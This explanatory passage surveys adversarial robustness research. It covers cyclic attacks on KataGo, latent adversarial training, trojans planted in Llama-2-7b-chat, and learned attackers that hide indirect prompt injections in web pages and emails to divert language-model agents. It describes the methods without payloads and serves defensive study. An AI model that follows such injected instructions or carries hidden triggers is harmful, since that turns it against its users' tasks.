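KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself. It is far better than any human, yet researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97 per cent of games. The adversary generally played so badly that amateurs could beat it, but it had learned to capture large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three defences against this cyclic attack.

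KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, by starting a small share of the training games from hand-written positions that showed the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training the adversary for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the mistake. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

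| Defence | New adversary | Search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | trained separately | 512 | 81% |
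| Nine rounds of training | trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The search figure measures how much the program looks ahead before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level once this figure reaches about 64. More search usually helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the adversary in the first row won only 27 per cent of games at a search figure of 65,536.

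The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games at a search level where the original adversary had won 97 per cent against the undefended program. But training it took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program it attacked. The adversary in the second row took 6 per cent and found a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

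In the nine rounds, the program learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95 per cent of games. Every later adversary still used a cyclic attack, but varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it in ways that make little difference to a human player. The program had apparently learned to handle particular versions of the attack rather than the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because an opponent that plays like the program does little to make it explore unusual positions.

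They suggest training against many more attacks, or using methods that build a population of strategies, such as policy-space response oracles. Finding the attacks would take most of the computation, since in their nine rounds it took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

### Disturbing a language model's activations

Text has no equivalent of a maximum force. An attacker can write anything, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so designers cannot list the possible attacks or easily limit their size. Latent adversarial training avoids this problem by disturbing a network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

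Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into an early part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those into an output. Training then looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

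where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the output is and $y_i$ is the correct answer. Ordinary adversarial training adds the disturbance $\delta_i$ to the input instead.

A real attacker cannot change the activations directly, but Casper and colleagues disturb them because they expect many failures to be easier to trigger there than through the input. An activation may represent a concept that many inputs share, so one disturbance could stand in for many attacks, much as Pinto and colleagues used forces to stand in for modelling errors. The allowed disturbances can also produce activations that no input can, so a network may train against impossible cases.

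Casper and colleagues first tested latent training on an image classifier, using 18 held-out attacks from the collection of Kaufmann and colleagues. It improved the best available trade-offs between accuracy on unattacked and attacked images by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most classifiers were less robust to the held-out attacks after ordinary adversarial training than before it.

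The benefit for text was smaller. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of injuries and tested it on misleading examples that people had written. Latent training improved the trade-off by only 1.1 per cent more than adversarial training. The difference may be small because adversarial training also needed no list of attacks, since its adversary disturbed the numbers that represent each word.

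They also planted eight trojans, hidden triggers that produce a fixed nonsense reply, in the language model Llama-2-7b-chat. They then tried to remove the trojans by training on data without the triggers. Latent training worked better than the other method on one data set and worse on another, and with some settings both methods made the trojans more persistent. They did not test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

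The designer still has to choose a layer to disturb and a budget $\epsilon$. Casper and colleagues found the results sensitive to the layer and saw no principled way to choose the budget. No measurement of real attacks gives a value for $\epsilon$, whereas an engineer can measure the force of wind in newtons. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later variant that aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours, so the designer lists harms instead of attacks.

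### Learned attackers for language-model agents

Researchers can also train a second language model to find attacks. A language-model agent reads web pages, emails and other outside material as it works, and an attacker can hide instructions there to divert it from the user's task. This is called indirect prompt injection. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two earlier methods for training attackers by reinforcement learning. They used the successful attacks from each to train the same agent, then tested it against three other attacks:

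| Attacker in training | Its success rate in training | Success of the strongest new attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% |

The more successful attacker produced the less robust agent. He and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of variety. Once an attacker finds a strategy that works, it gets the most reward by repeating that strategy in different words, much like the wind that always blows from the same side. Both methods reward variety only in the wording. The comparison covers just two methods, which may differ in other ways that matter.

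The PIPETTE method breaks attacks down into reusable components and rewards a successful attack if components from earlier ones cannot explain it. He et al. then tested the trained agents on AgentDojo, a standard collection of tasks, against attackers that revised their attempts in response to the agent's behaviour. These attackers succeeded in 0 to 10 per cent of cases across three models. The agents also completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before, so they were not resisting attacks simply by refusing to work. A different method of attack might succeed more often.

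Other methods train attacker and defender together. *CoER* (2026) has each side practise against current and past opponents, which keeps old attacks in the training. It first shows the attacker a variety of successful examples, because an untrained attacker seldom succeeds and so gets little reward to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker in advance, so that the defender does not dominate. With the inverted pendulum, by contrast, the adversary learned too fast.

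### Attackers adapt, but wind does not

Robots, Go programs and language models all learn to handle the situations they practised, and may or may not cope with others. But an attacker can study the finished system, find a weakness and use it repeatedly, whereas wind does not respond to what a robot has learned. If only one gust pattern in a million topples a robot, it will rarely fall, so good average performance may be enough against the weather. Good average performance offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for the one text in a million that misleads an agent and, after finding it, send it every time.

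Past data are also less useful against attackers. A record of gusts remains a reasonable guide while the robot works in the same place, but a successful defence gives attackers a reason to try something new. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained on earlier advertisements.

For the same reason, a fixed list of attacks is a poor test of a defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker directly against each defended model, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. Training a new adversary against a robot's policy is useful too, but the adversary's success rate can greatly overstate the risk from wind, which isn't chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

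Robots can also have intelligent opponents. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports two runs, one with a driving system and one with a humanoid, in which attackers and defenders revised their programs over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and in the fifth and sixth generations the attacker targeted the new defence itself. With only one run per system, we cannot tell how often this would happen. But if a robot may face an attacker, its designer cannot rely on a perturbation set based only on measured winds and floors.
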